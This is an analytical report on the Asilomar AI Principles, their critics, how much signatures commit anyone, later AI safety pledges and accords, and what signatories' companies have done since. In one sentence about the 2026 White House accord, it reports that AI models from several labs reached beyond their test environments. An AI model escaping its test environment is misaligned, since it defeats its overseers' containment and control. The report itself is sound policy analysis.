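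Principle 23 covers the purpose of superintelligence and who benefits from it, but doesn't specify who may build it. A private company could therefore build it and still claim to follow the principle. For example, a company might use superintelligence to discover a cure for cancer and sell it at a large profit. Patients everywhere could benefit, but the owners would benefit much more. "For the benefit of all humanity" could mean that everyone gains something, gets a fair share, or has a say. Tegmark pointed out in his interview with FLI that western Europe and the United States have different traditions on sharing wealth, so even rich democracies might disagree about what the phrase means.

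The phrase "widely shared ethical ideals" is also hard to apply. Suppose a terminally ill patient asks a superintelligent medical adviser for help to die. Protecting life and relieving suffering are both widely shared ideals, but they conflict here, and countries have different laws on assisted dying. Lin called principle 23 perhaps the most ambitious, and told Conn that if people did not have a common set of values, someone would have to decide whose ethics to follow.

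### Hibbard's case for more transparency

Hibbard refused to sign because he thought the principles' transparency provisions were much too narrow. Principles 7 and 8 call for explanations when AI causes harm or plays a part in judicial decisions. Hibbard thought advanced AI could influence people too subtly for them to notice, and that they would not ask for an explanation of a harm they had not noticed. He therefore wanted the developers of every advanced AI system to tell the public what it was for and how it worked.

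Political advertising was one of his examples. Many internet services are free because clients pay to include persuasive messages. He argued that if people came to rely on intelligent machines as constant companions, the machines could shape their opinions and create strong pressure to conform. Principle 12 would give people control of the data they generated, but he complained that it did not cover how companies used the data.

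Hibbard also valued transparency because the other principles were ambiguous. People disagree about what a healthy society is, so those who control AI could interpret principle 17 in many ways. Principles 14 and 15 might permit subsistence payments to people who had lost their jobs while the owners of AI became enormously rich. Unless the public could see what AI systems were doing, it would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles reasonably.

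Hibbard answered the objection that publishing the methods would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that algorithms gave only a small advantage because developers also needed large amounts of data, and that governments could detect secret projects by their use of computers, electricity and networks. He added that respectable companies can hide wrongdoing too, as Volkswagen did with its software for cheating on emissions tests. Another objection was that companies and countries would lose their competitive advantage. He accepted this but thought the stakes were high enough to justify the loss.

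Hibbard is persuasive about harms that nobody notices, but detecting them does not require publishing everything. Independent auditors could inspect a system's purpose and methods without revealing them to criminals or competitors, much as principle 8 provides for judicial decisions. His reply about data is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker who could copy a trained system would not need to collect the data again.

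FLI had invited Hibbard to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar. He believed that he or his colleagues David Hanson or Ben Goertzel could have argued there for a strong transparency principle. They might have persuaded some guests, but 16 objectors out of 150 could still have removed it, and companies had an obvious reason to object. Gizmodo said that even the openness among researchers in principle 4 seemed like a "pipe dream" in such a competitive industry. Aguirre acknowledged the difficulty but hoped that the Partnership on AI, a group formed by technology companies, would make sharing information worthwhile.

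### Setting standards without a profession

Lin had another reason to doubt that the principles could work as professional standards. Doctors, lawyers and architects need training and a licence, and their professions have codes of ethics. It is hard to write such a code for AI because it is unclear who belongs to the profession. AI has "no cohesive identity", he told Gizmodo. Programmers, roboticists and statisticians all work on it, and anyone who can write code can join them, whether at Google or at home.

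The lack of a common profession matters less for the most advanced systems. Aguirre observed that most of the real progress so far had come from a few "powerhouses" such as Google, IBM and Facebook. A standard for a handful of companies does not require licensing every programmer. The lack of a common profession matters more for principles 7 and 12, because small firms can also build systems that cause harm or misuse personal data.

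Lin also thought that the principles on research goals and shared benefit assumed consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best overall results. Under Principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", which could permit serious harm to a few for the sake of many. Principle 11 partly addresses this problem by including human rights and dignity. However, FLI did not rank the principles, so it is unclear which of the two takes priority when they conflict.

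Aguirre defended the vagueness. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", he told Gizmodo about the principle on beneficial intelligence. He wanted developers to think about the effects of their tools instead of just making them stronger and faster. This is a good defence of a text meant to start a discussion, but not of one that people want to use to judge a laboratory's conduct. Lin saw the principles as a starting point when he signed. He thought they were heading in the right direction and would need more work to clarify them.

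### An invited group writing for humanity

Blue and Hogan (2024) argued in *Getting democracy wrong* that the invitation-only meeting let people with an interest in AI set the terms of the public debate. In their view, it also promoted longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future should be a major priority now, and helped the industry keep control of how governments regulated AI.

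They drew on the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Berg, one of its organisers, thought it had succeeded because the scientists concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address, such as organisms escaping from a laboratory. Twenty-five years later, several of the original organisers attended a follow-up meeting, where participants concluded that the model was no longer suitable. Public opinion on biotechnology had become polarised, and scientists had stronger commercial interests in the outcome.

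This comparison is the best part of the criticism. Biologists know more than other people about containing bacteria, so they have good reason to lead a discussion of it. AI researchers have similar expertise on principle 6, about safe and secure systems, but they have no special authority to decide what "widely shared ethical ideals" are or how to share the wealth from AI. Tegmark agreed, at least in general. He told FLI's interviewer that the choice of goals for AI could not be left to "tech nerds like myself", because everybody's future was at stake.

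Other parts of the article are less reliable. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, several times the number in FLI's records. They also claimed that the sessions were partly about ways to get around regulation, but the session description they quoted was about how laws and treaties could keep pace with AI. Neither mistake affects their main point about who was included.

The Future of Life Institute defends its invitation-only conferences on the grounds that experts from industry and academia can improve "common understanding" by meeting. Aguirre said the aim was to involve a diverse group while relying on the knowledge of the people who built the systems. The guests included people from outside technology, among them the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union. But most guests were American or European,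 and none formally represented the public.

FLI also opened an online forum, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment on each principle after the guests had voted. Moderators allowed disagreement but rejected posts that were rude, off-topic or very long. The forum offered no way to change the text, and Gizmodo noted that the principles had no procedure for updating them.

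### The number of signatures

GeekWire counted more than 800 signatures on the principles in January 2017, and Gizmodo soon reported nearly 2,300, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. FLI's page still has an old count of 3,542 signatures, from 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others.

The principles had reached their current total of 5,720 signatures by June 2023. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), a resolution supporting the principles, gives the total as 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) dates the resolution's introduction to 12 June 2023. FLI's counter still shows the same figure, so either nobody has signed since then or FLI has stopped updating it.

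Researchers made up about 38% of the signatories in Gizmodo's count and 31% by June 2023. The later signatures broadened support for the principles beyond the field, but the objection about who wrote them still applies, because people who signed online had to accept all 23 principles as the guests at Asilomar had rewritten them.

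## What a signature committed anyone to do

Signing the 2015 letter or the Asilomar principles did not commit anyone to do anything. Signatories only gave their opinion of what AI research needed or how the technology should develop. Some of them, or their companies, later signed more demanding documents.

### Five questions about a commitment

Five questions help to separate a commitment from an opinion:

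1. Whom does the text bind?
2. What does it require them to do, or not to do?
3. When does the duty begin?
4. Who checks whether they comply?
5. What happens if they do not?

A text that doesn't commit anyone to a specific action is at most an endorsement. A commitment is stronger if it has a deadline, someone checks whether it is kept, and breaking it has consequences. Musk's pledge of $10 million for safety research was specific enough to be a commitment, but it was a weak one because nobody was responsible for checking whether he paid.

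Signatories of the 2015 letter "recommend" more research and "believe" that it is important and timely. They do not promise to do the research, pay for it or change their own projects. A lab head who signed and never hired a safety researcher might look inconsistent but would not have broken a promise.

The Asilomar principles are worded more strictly in places, but even the three that use "must" (13, 21 and 22) require nothing of any particular person or company. Their grammatical subjects are the use of AI on personal data, the risks of AI, and self-improving systems. Principle 9 describes designers and builders as having a responsibility, without using "should" or "must".

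Principle 5 addresses teams that develop AI, which would include DeepMind and OpenAI, but the signatories were individuals. Principle 19 is about the signatories themselves ("we should avoid strong assumptions"), but nobody can check what another person assumes.

The Future of Life Institute treats the signatures as endorsements too. On its web page, it invites visitors to "demonstrate your support" by signing and lists non-researchers under "Other Endorsers". Blue and Hogan nevertheless describe the principles as "a voluntary commitment" by the signatories, which is true only in the loose sense that someone can be committed to an ideal.

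### Later documents that asked for more

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had already signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits signatories to "neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of such weapons. Some of the same people had earlier asked the United Nations to consider regulation, but according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), this was their first promise about their own conduct.

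The pledge is a real commitment, but it provides for no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It also doesn't define "support". A company that sold an army general software for recognising objects in photographs could say it had supported only photo analysis, even if the army later built the software into a weapon that picks its own targets.

OpenAI published its Charter the same year. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

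The Charter does not specify whose estimate of a rival's chance of success counts, or who decides whether the rival is "value-aligned". A rival might put its own chance at 60% while OpenAI's staff put it at 40%. Even if both sides agreed on 60%, OpenAI could reply that a better-than-even chance was only a typical trigger. The Charter also requires OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, which gives its managers a reason to keep competing.

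OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, and the person it protects can normally sue if it is broken. The Charter names no one who could sue on humanity's behalf. OpenAI can also change its mind, since it made the promise alone. index.vn, a news website, reported that a newer set of OpenAI principles leaves out the offer to step aside.

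The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 16 companies took part. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. A company could easily keep this last promise by setting its thresholds very high, but outsiders could see whether it had published a framework on time.

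In September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its terms include internal controls on AI models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". No sentence in the Asilomar principles names a party and a task, as that one does.

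The accord is vaguer about how the checking will work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Officials have since given the signatories a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, found no formal enforcement mechanism and quoted Trump's description of the accord as "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

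The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is more like the 2015 letter. Its signatories declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not specify who should act.

| Document | Whom it binds | To do what | From when | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Nobody | Nothing; recommends research | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
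| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Nobody by name | Nothing specific | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| Weapons pledge, 2018 | Each signatory | Not take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons | On signing | Nobody | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Stop competing with a safe project that is close to AGI, and help it | When a rival is close | OpenAI itself | Nothing specified |
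| Statement on extinction risk, 2023 | Nobody | Nothing; calls for a global priority | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company | Publish a safety framework; hold back models whose risks are too high | Framework due by February 2025 | Mostly the company; the public can read the framework | No penalty |
| White House accord, 2026 | Each company | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Officials set a deadline for the auditor | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | The company fixes the problem; no penalty |

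### Who signed which document

The next table lists the future lab leaders whose signatures are confirmed. Others may also have signed.

| Document | Future lab leaders | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Musk, Sutskever | None |
| Asilomar principles | Hassabis, Musk | None |
| Weapons pledge | Hassabis, Musk | Google DeepMind and many others |
| OpenAI Charter | No individual signatures | OpenAI |
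| Statement on extinction risk | Hassabis, Legg, Altman, Amodei, Sutskever | None |
| Seoul commitments | No individual signatures | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft and others |
| White House accord | Amodei and Musk, for their companies | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Nvidia |

DSIAC's headline has DeepMind's "founders", in the plural, signing the weapons pledge, so Legg or Suleyman probably signed it as well.

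Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names Sundar Pichai as the signatory for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, so neither Hassabis nor Altman signed the accord himself. This doesn't change what their companies promised, because the executives signed for their companies, unlike the signatories of 2015 and 2017. Microsoft, where Suleyman heads the AI division, is not one of the six. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, joined neither the accord nor the Seoul commitments.

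### A signatory who changes employer

Sutskever's signature on the 2015 letter expressed his own opinion, which he was free to revise. It did not bind Google, his employer at the time, because Google had not authorised him to sign for it. It also did not bind the two companies he later helped to found, because neither existed yet.

A researcher who personally signed the weapons pledge would still have to keep it in a new job. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, so it would still have to keep the pledge if Hassabis left. Similarly, the Charter still applied to OpenAI after Sutskever left, but it did not apply to his new company, Safe Superintelligence.

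### A company founded after its founder signed

Musk signed the 2015 letter, the Asilomar principles and the weapons pledge years before he founded xAI. A company is legally separate from its founder, so his signatures did not bind xAI. Its own obligations began with the Seoul commitments. The weapons pledge still applies to what Musk does at xAI, so he would break it if the company built a lethal autonomous weapon under his direction.

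The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause is a closer case. Musk signed it, as Fortune reported, and launched xAI before the six months were over. The signatories had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, not to refrain from founding companies, so the launch was less inconsistent than it looks. They also made this demand of laboratories in general, so Musk's signature was not a promise about a company he might start later.

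### A signatory who rejects one of the principles

FLI collected one signature for all 23 principles, whereas governments can often join a treaty with reservations about particular articles. LeCun agreed to the principles although he is sceptical of existential risk, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide. His scepticism may not have conflicted with any of them. Principle 21 calls for efforts in proportion to a risk's expected impact, so someone who thinks that the expected impact of a catastrophe is close to zero can accept it and do very little.

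Other disagreements are harder to reconcile with a signature. A signatory might think that their country needs lethal autonomous weapons before its enemies have them, which conflicts with principle 18. By signing, that person would overstate their agreement, and publishing the exception would be more honest. But they would not breach anything, because the principles contain no promise.

### California's resolutions

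In August 2018, California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting the principles. The Senate vote was 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute (2018) welcomed the legislature to its list of endorsers.

In August 2023 the Assembly, California's lower house, passed a second resolution by 74 votes to 0. An Assembly committee analysis called it "virtually identical" to the first. The resolution then went to the Senate's Judiciary Committee and never came out, so CalMatters' tracking page, *ACR 96* (2023), lists it as failed. The State of California entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but that was the last day of the two-year legislative session, so the label is probably a mistake about what happened when the session ended.

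Neither resolution imposed a duty on an AI company. In the 2023 text, the legislature "expresses its support" for the principles as "guiding values" for AI and related policy. The only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to the resolution's author. No organisation registered support or opposition, which suggests that companies did not expect the resolution to affect them.

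Bills with practical consequences did worse in the same session. A bill to create rules for automated decision tools and another to set up a state office for AI had both stalled in committees that review spending by the time the Assembly voted on the resolution. Bills fail for many reasons, including cost, but the contrast shows that the unanimous vote for the principles revealed little about legislators' willingness to regulate AI.

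### The case that signatures are cheap talk

In game theory, cheap talk is a message that neither binds the sender nor requires them to give anything up. If careful and careless laboratories are almost equally willing to sign a statement, a signature is very weak evidence that a laboratory is careful.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 laboratories are careful and 50 are careless. If 48 careful and 45 careless laboratories sign a general statement, 52% of the signatories are careful, compared with 50% of all laboratories. If 30 careful and only 5 careless laboratories sign an agreement to admit outside inspectors, 86% of the signatories are careful. The difference arises because a laboratory with something to hide has more to lose from inspection.

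Altman's choices in 2023 fit this view. He criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune (2023) reported. He then signed the statement on extinction risk, which contained no call for a pause. But his choices also fit a simpler explanation, that he thought the risk was serious and a pause was the wrong response.

Research on ethics principles gives the sceptics some support. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford philosopher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-established professional norms, know from experience how to apply their principles, and can lose their licences. He argued that AI developers had no equivalents, and that agreement on broad principles could hide deep political disagreements. This goes further than Lin's point that AI has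 no clear profession, because even a well-defined profession would need ways to apply its principles and punish misconduct.

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions, and told some participants to consider the code. Those participants' answers did not differ noticeably from the control group's. This is good evidence that showing people a code has little immediate effect. It is weaker evidence about signatures, because the participants were answering hypothetical questions and had made no public statement that anyone could quote back to them.

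Cheap talk can still convey information, especially when someone refuses to take part. In the invented example, only two of the seven laboratories that do not sign the general statement are careful. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that no leaders from Meta had signed. LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, openly doubted that AI was an existential risk, so the company's absence is not evidence of carelessness. But it did reveal a disagreement between the companies that a unanimous statement would not have shown.

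### The case for public pressure

Employees, journalists and customers can quote a public statement back to the people who signed it. Someone who has endorsed cooperation on safety will find it harder to defend cutting corners than someone who never mentioned the subject. People dislike hypocrisy as well as broken promises, so this pressure exists even if the signer promised nothing.

How well it works depends on whether anyone would notice. Suppose a company can save $50 million by skipping a safety test but would lose $200 million in business if the public found out. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected loss is $20 million, so skipping the test pays. If an outside auditor raises that chance to 50%, the expected loss is $100 million, and skipping the test no longer pays. The company breaks even at a 25% chance of discovery. These figures are invented too, but they show why it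 matters who checks.

Vague wording protects a laboratory even when its actions are public. If a laboratory cuts its safety tests to half their length, critics can accuse it of ignoring principle 5, and it can reply that the shorter tests are good enough. Critics would have a stronger case under the Seoul commitments if the laboratory had missed the deadline for its framework.

Specific promises also make it possible to measure compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that companies had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so some low scores may reflect secrecy instead of broken promises. Scoring compliance with the Asilomar principles would require inventing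 most of the standards first.

The law can add to the pressure even when a document sets no penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and it has brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy policies. Baker Botts reported that the FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. A company that announced an independent audit and never held one could be vulnerable, but a company faces little legal risk from its founder having once agreed that AI should benefit humanity, because that statement is too general to be false.

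*What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, identifies a less direct effect of the White House accord. The lawyers write that voluntary commitments can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done. If six leading developers use outside auditors, an injured person could argue that a seventh was careless not to. The argument works only if companies have adopted a recognisable practice, and the Asilomar principles do not describe one.

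### The case that endorsements prepare for firmer rules

Another defence of the letter and the principles is that people rarely accept binding rules on a subject before they agree it matters. Public signatures can create common knowledge of that agreement, much as Alexander thought the Asilomar conference did for safety research. On this view, it is a mistake to judge the 2015 letter by whether it alone changed anyone's behaviour.

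The first Asilomar conferences are the best precedent. Biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA research in 1974 and recommended containment measures at Asilomar the next year. In 1976, as Blue and Hogan recount, the US National Institutes of Health turned the containment principles into guidelines for the research it funded, which made the scientists' voluntary agreement a condition for receiving public money.

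The National Institutes of Health could enforce containment because the biologists needed government grants. The largest AI companies raise their money from investors and customers, so no grant-maker can enforce the Asilomar principles in the same way. Governments would have to use legislation, or perhaps their power as customers. The biologists' recommendations, which called for physical and biological barriers to stop organisms from escaping, were also specific enough to become rules. A government that wanted to enforce principle 4, on a culture of trust, would have to work out what the principle required.

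In its 2023 pause letter, FLI supported its demand for a six-month pause by quoting principle 20, on managing advanced AI with due care, which Hassabis had endorsed. Yet Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support the letter, according to the online guide to open letters. The others could accept that AI needed great care and still deny that this required a pause.

Agreement in the wider field was similarly shallow. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of AI guidelines from around the world. Five themes appeared in more than half of them: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. No theme appeared in all 84, and the guidelines differed over what the themes meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. Shared vocabulary is useful to lawmakers, but they still have to settle these disagreements.

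The White House accord's voluntary commitments could lead to firmer rules. Its signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump has also created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. It is hard to credit the Asilomar principles with any of this. Infosecurity Magazine connected the accord's wording on hacking to recent incidents in which AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

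Voluntary documents can also take the place of regulation. Blue and Hogan cite critics who regard ethics principles as a way for companies to avoid regulation, and Trump presented the accord as an alternative to new safety rules. The companies' response to proposed legislation will be better evidence than the accord's wording. The voluntary promise will have helped to prepare for a law requiring outside audits if the companies support one, but the critics will have been right if the companies cite the accord as a reason not to pass it.

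## What the signatories' companies have done since

Most of the Asilomar principles are so vague that it is hard to show a signatory's company has broken them. The five that bear most directly on how a laboratory behaves cover research funding (2), racing (5), autonomous weapons (18), self-improving systems (22) and superintelligence (23). The evidence against the companies is stronger where they made specific promises of their own, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling superintelligence.

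### Which companies to judge

Among the future lab leaders, only Hassabis and Musk are confirmed signatories of the principles, so the companies to judge are Google DeepMind and xAI. GeekWire named both men as supporters in January 2017. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, describes Hassabis as DeepMind's chair and as chief scientist of its owner, Alphabet, so he may no longer run DeepMind day to day. xAI is now also called SpaceXAI.

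OpenAI is a useful comparison, but there is no confirmation that Altman or Sutskever signed the principles. If OpenAI falls short of a principle, that does not show that Altman ignored something he had endorsed. Too little is public about Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's current company, to judge it.

The signatories signed as individuals, whereas companies act through boards, owners and many managers. The link between a signatory's views and the company's actions is closest at xAI, because Musk controls it. At Google DeepMind, Alphabet's management might make a decision that Hassabis opposed, and outsiders would usually not find out.

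### The AI Safety Index

FLI now grades the companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the 2026 index, published in July, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table shows their grades for three of the companies and the overall results from the 2025 index.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, winter 2025 | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.17) |
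| Overall, summer 2026 | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D- |
| Current harms | C | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | C | C- | F |
| Information sharing | B- | B- | D |

Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. On FLI's scale, a C is worth 2.0 points and a C+ is worth 2.3. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points, so its lower grade means little. xAI's score fell by more than two-fifths, and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, may account for some of that drop.

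The grades assess how companies manage risk. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs.

FLI is not neutral, since it published the Asilomar principles and wants a prohibition on superintelligence. Russell, who drafted the 2015 letter, is one of the seven reviewers. Companies score higher on one indicator if they endorsed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, and on another if they answered FLI's survey. xAI did not answer the survey, so the reviewers may have missed work that the company keeps private. But both indicators belong to the information sharing area, and xAI also did badly in the other five.

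### Research funding

Under Principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. In July 2023 OpenAI promised much more. It set up a team called Superalignment, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined, and said the team would get "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips.

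Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received anything close to that, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

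The sources disagreed about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman and then stopped working at the company. They thought the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which would make the shortage harder to blame on the conflict over Altman.

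The promise covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be provided by July 2027. This was a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute if the total grew. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect an equal amount each year or very little until the fourth year.

When the team closed, only ten months of the four years had passed. Equal monthly deliveries would have given it about 4% of the July 2023 total by then (20% × 10/48), so receiving far less than 20% does not prove that OpenAI broke its word. Tech Brew, summarising a later investigation by The New Yorker, put the team's share at 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. If that is a share of the July 2023 total, the team got between a quarter and half of what equal deliveries would have provided.

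Once OpenAI had disbanded the team, it could no longer make up the difference to them, though it could have given the computing power to other researchers working on the same problem. OpenAI did not respond when Kahn asked for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike but did not account for the 20%. They wrote that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and they put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to future ones. That is a reasonable view of which research is useful, but it differs from what OpenAI had promised in 2023.

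OpenAI therefore probably broke its own promise, but it did not break principle 2, because it funded some safety research alongside its investment in AI and the principle sets no minimum. In December 2023, for example, the Superalignment team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one.

xAI is the more difficult case. The Future of Life Institute reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. If they are right, xAI may have invested in more capable AI without the accompanying research. Musk could point to the money he pledged in 2015, but he made that pledge eight years before launching xAI, and it did not accompany xAI's investments in any normal sense. A better defence is that ordinary security work counts under principle 2, so even xAI can probably claim to comply.

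### Race avoidance

Principle 5 asks developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The main evidence against Google DeepMind and OpenAI is that they have made their caution depend more on what their rivals do. The reviewers found that both companies, like Anthropic and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached dangerous levels of capability. Some of the companies cited conditions that depend on competitors' actions. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Tegmark accused the industry of "sprinting toward a cliff".

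OpenAI's version, from April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not add much to the overall risk.

There is a serious argument for such clauses. If a careful laboratory stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may reach the most dangerous systems first. In that case, pausing alone would reduce the careful laboratory's influence without making anyone safer. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international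 effort to develop ways of slowing AI research deliberately.

A clause of this kind could help laboratories cooperate. In the example of laboratories A and B deciding whether to test their systems, each gets 5 if both test and 2 if both skip, but one that skips alone gets 7. If B will skip as soon as A does, A can get only 5 or 2, so it tests. This works only if B finds out that A has skipped before A gains anything. OpenAI's clause applied after a rival had released its system, when the rival would already have its 7. The clause protects OpenAI from falling behind but does little to discourage the rival from skipping tests.

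The clauses have another weakness when several laboratories have them, because each laboratory can lower its standards to match the least careful competitor. The reviewers found that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, so a rival could use an xAI release as a reason to relax its own standards.

There is also some evidence of cooperation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. The reviewers also gave OpenAI credit for working with a variety of outside testers. This is close to the cooperation described in principle 5, although testing each other's finished models is not an agreement on how long each company must test before a release.

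The leaders' public statements went much further in 2026. Hassabis said early in the year that he would support a pause, and OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed having the option to slow or stop. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that this support depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first, and nobody defined what would start or end a pause.

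On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. The four men's companies signed the White House accord later that month.

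In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) noted that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. They listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit, and Trump's opposition. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, which gave them a reason to keep impressing investors. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work, and a delay of even a few months has at least a measurable financial cost.

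Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement by the end of November. Hassabis had endorsed a proposal by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Suleyman, who signed the 2015 letter and runs Microsoft's AI division, said there was "no path forward without regulation". The reviewers had warned in July that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Four companies can agree on a testing standard among themselves in a few months if they want one, though that is a short time for an international agreement.

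Principle 5 gives grounds to criticise a company that refuses all cooperation, which none of these three does. It does not define how much cooperation is enough, and without agreed safety standards it is hard to prove that any of them has cut corners.

### Autonomous weapons

Under Principle 18, an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. In 2018 Google pledged in its AI principles not to build weapons, but it removed that pledge in February 2025. By July 2025 the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had previously banned military uses and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, while xAI was already looking for defence work.

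Hassabis personally defended Google's change in a blog post with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Whether this position conflicts with what he signed depends on how the military uses the technology.

A military contract is not by itself a breach. An army can use a language model to translate documents, schedule aircraft repairs or find weaknesses in its own software without selecting or attacking anyone. Software that suggests targets is much closer to a weapon, but if a person decides on each attack, it is not a lethal autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Principle 18 is also only against an arms race in such weapons, not the weapons themselves.

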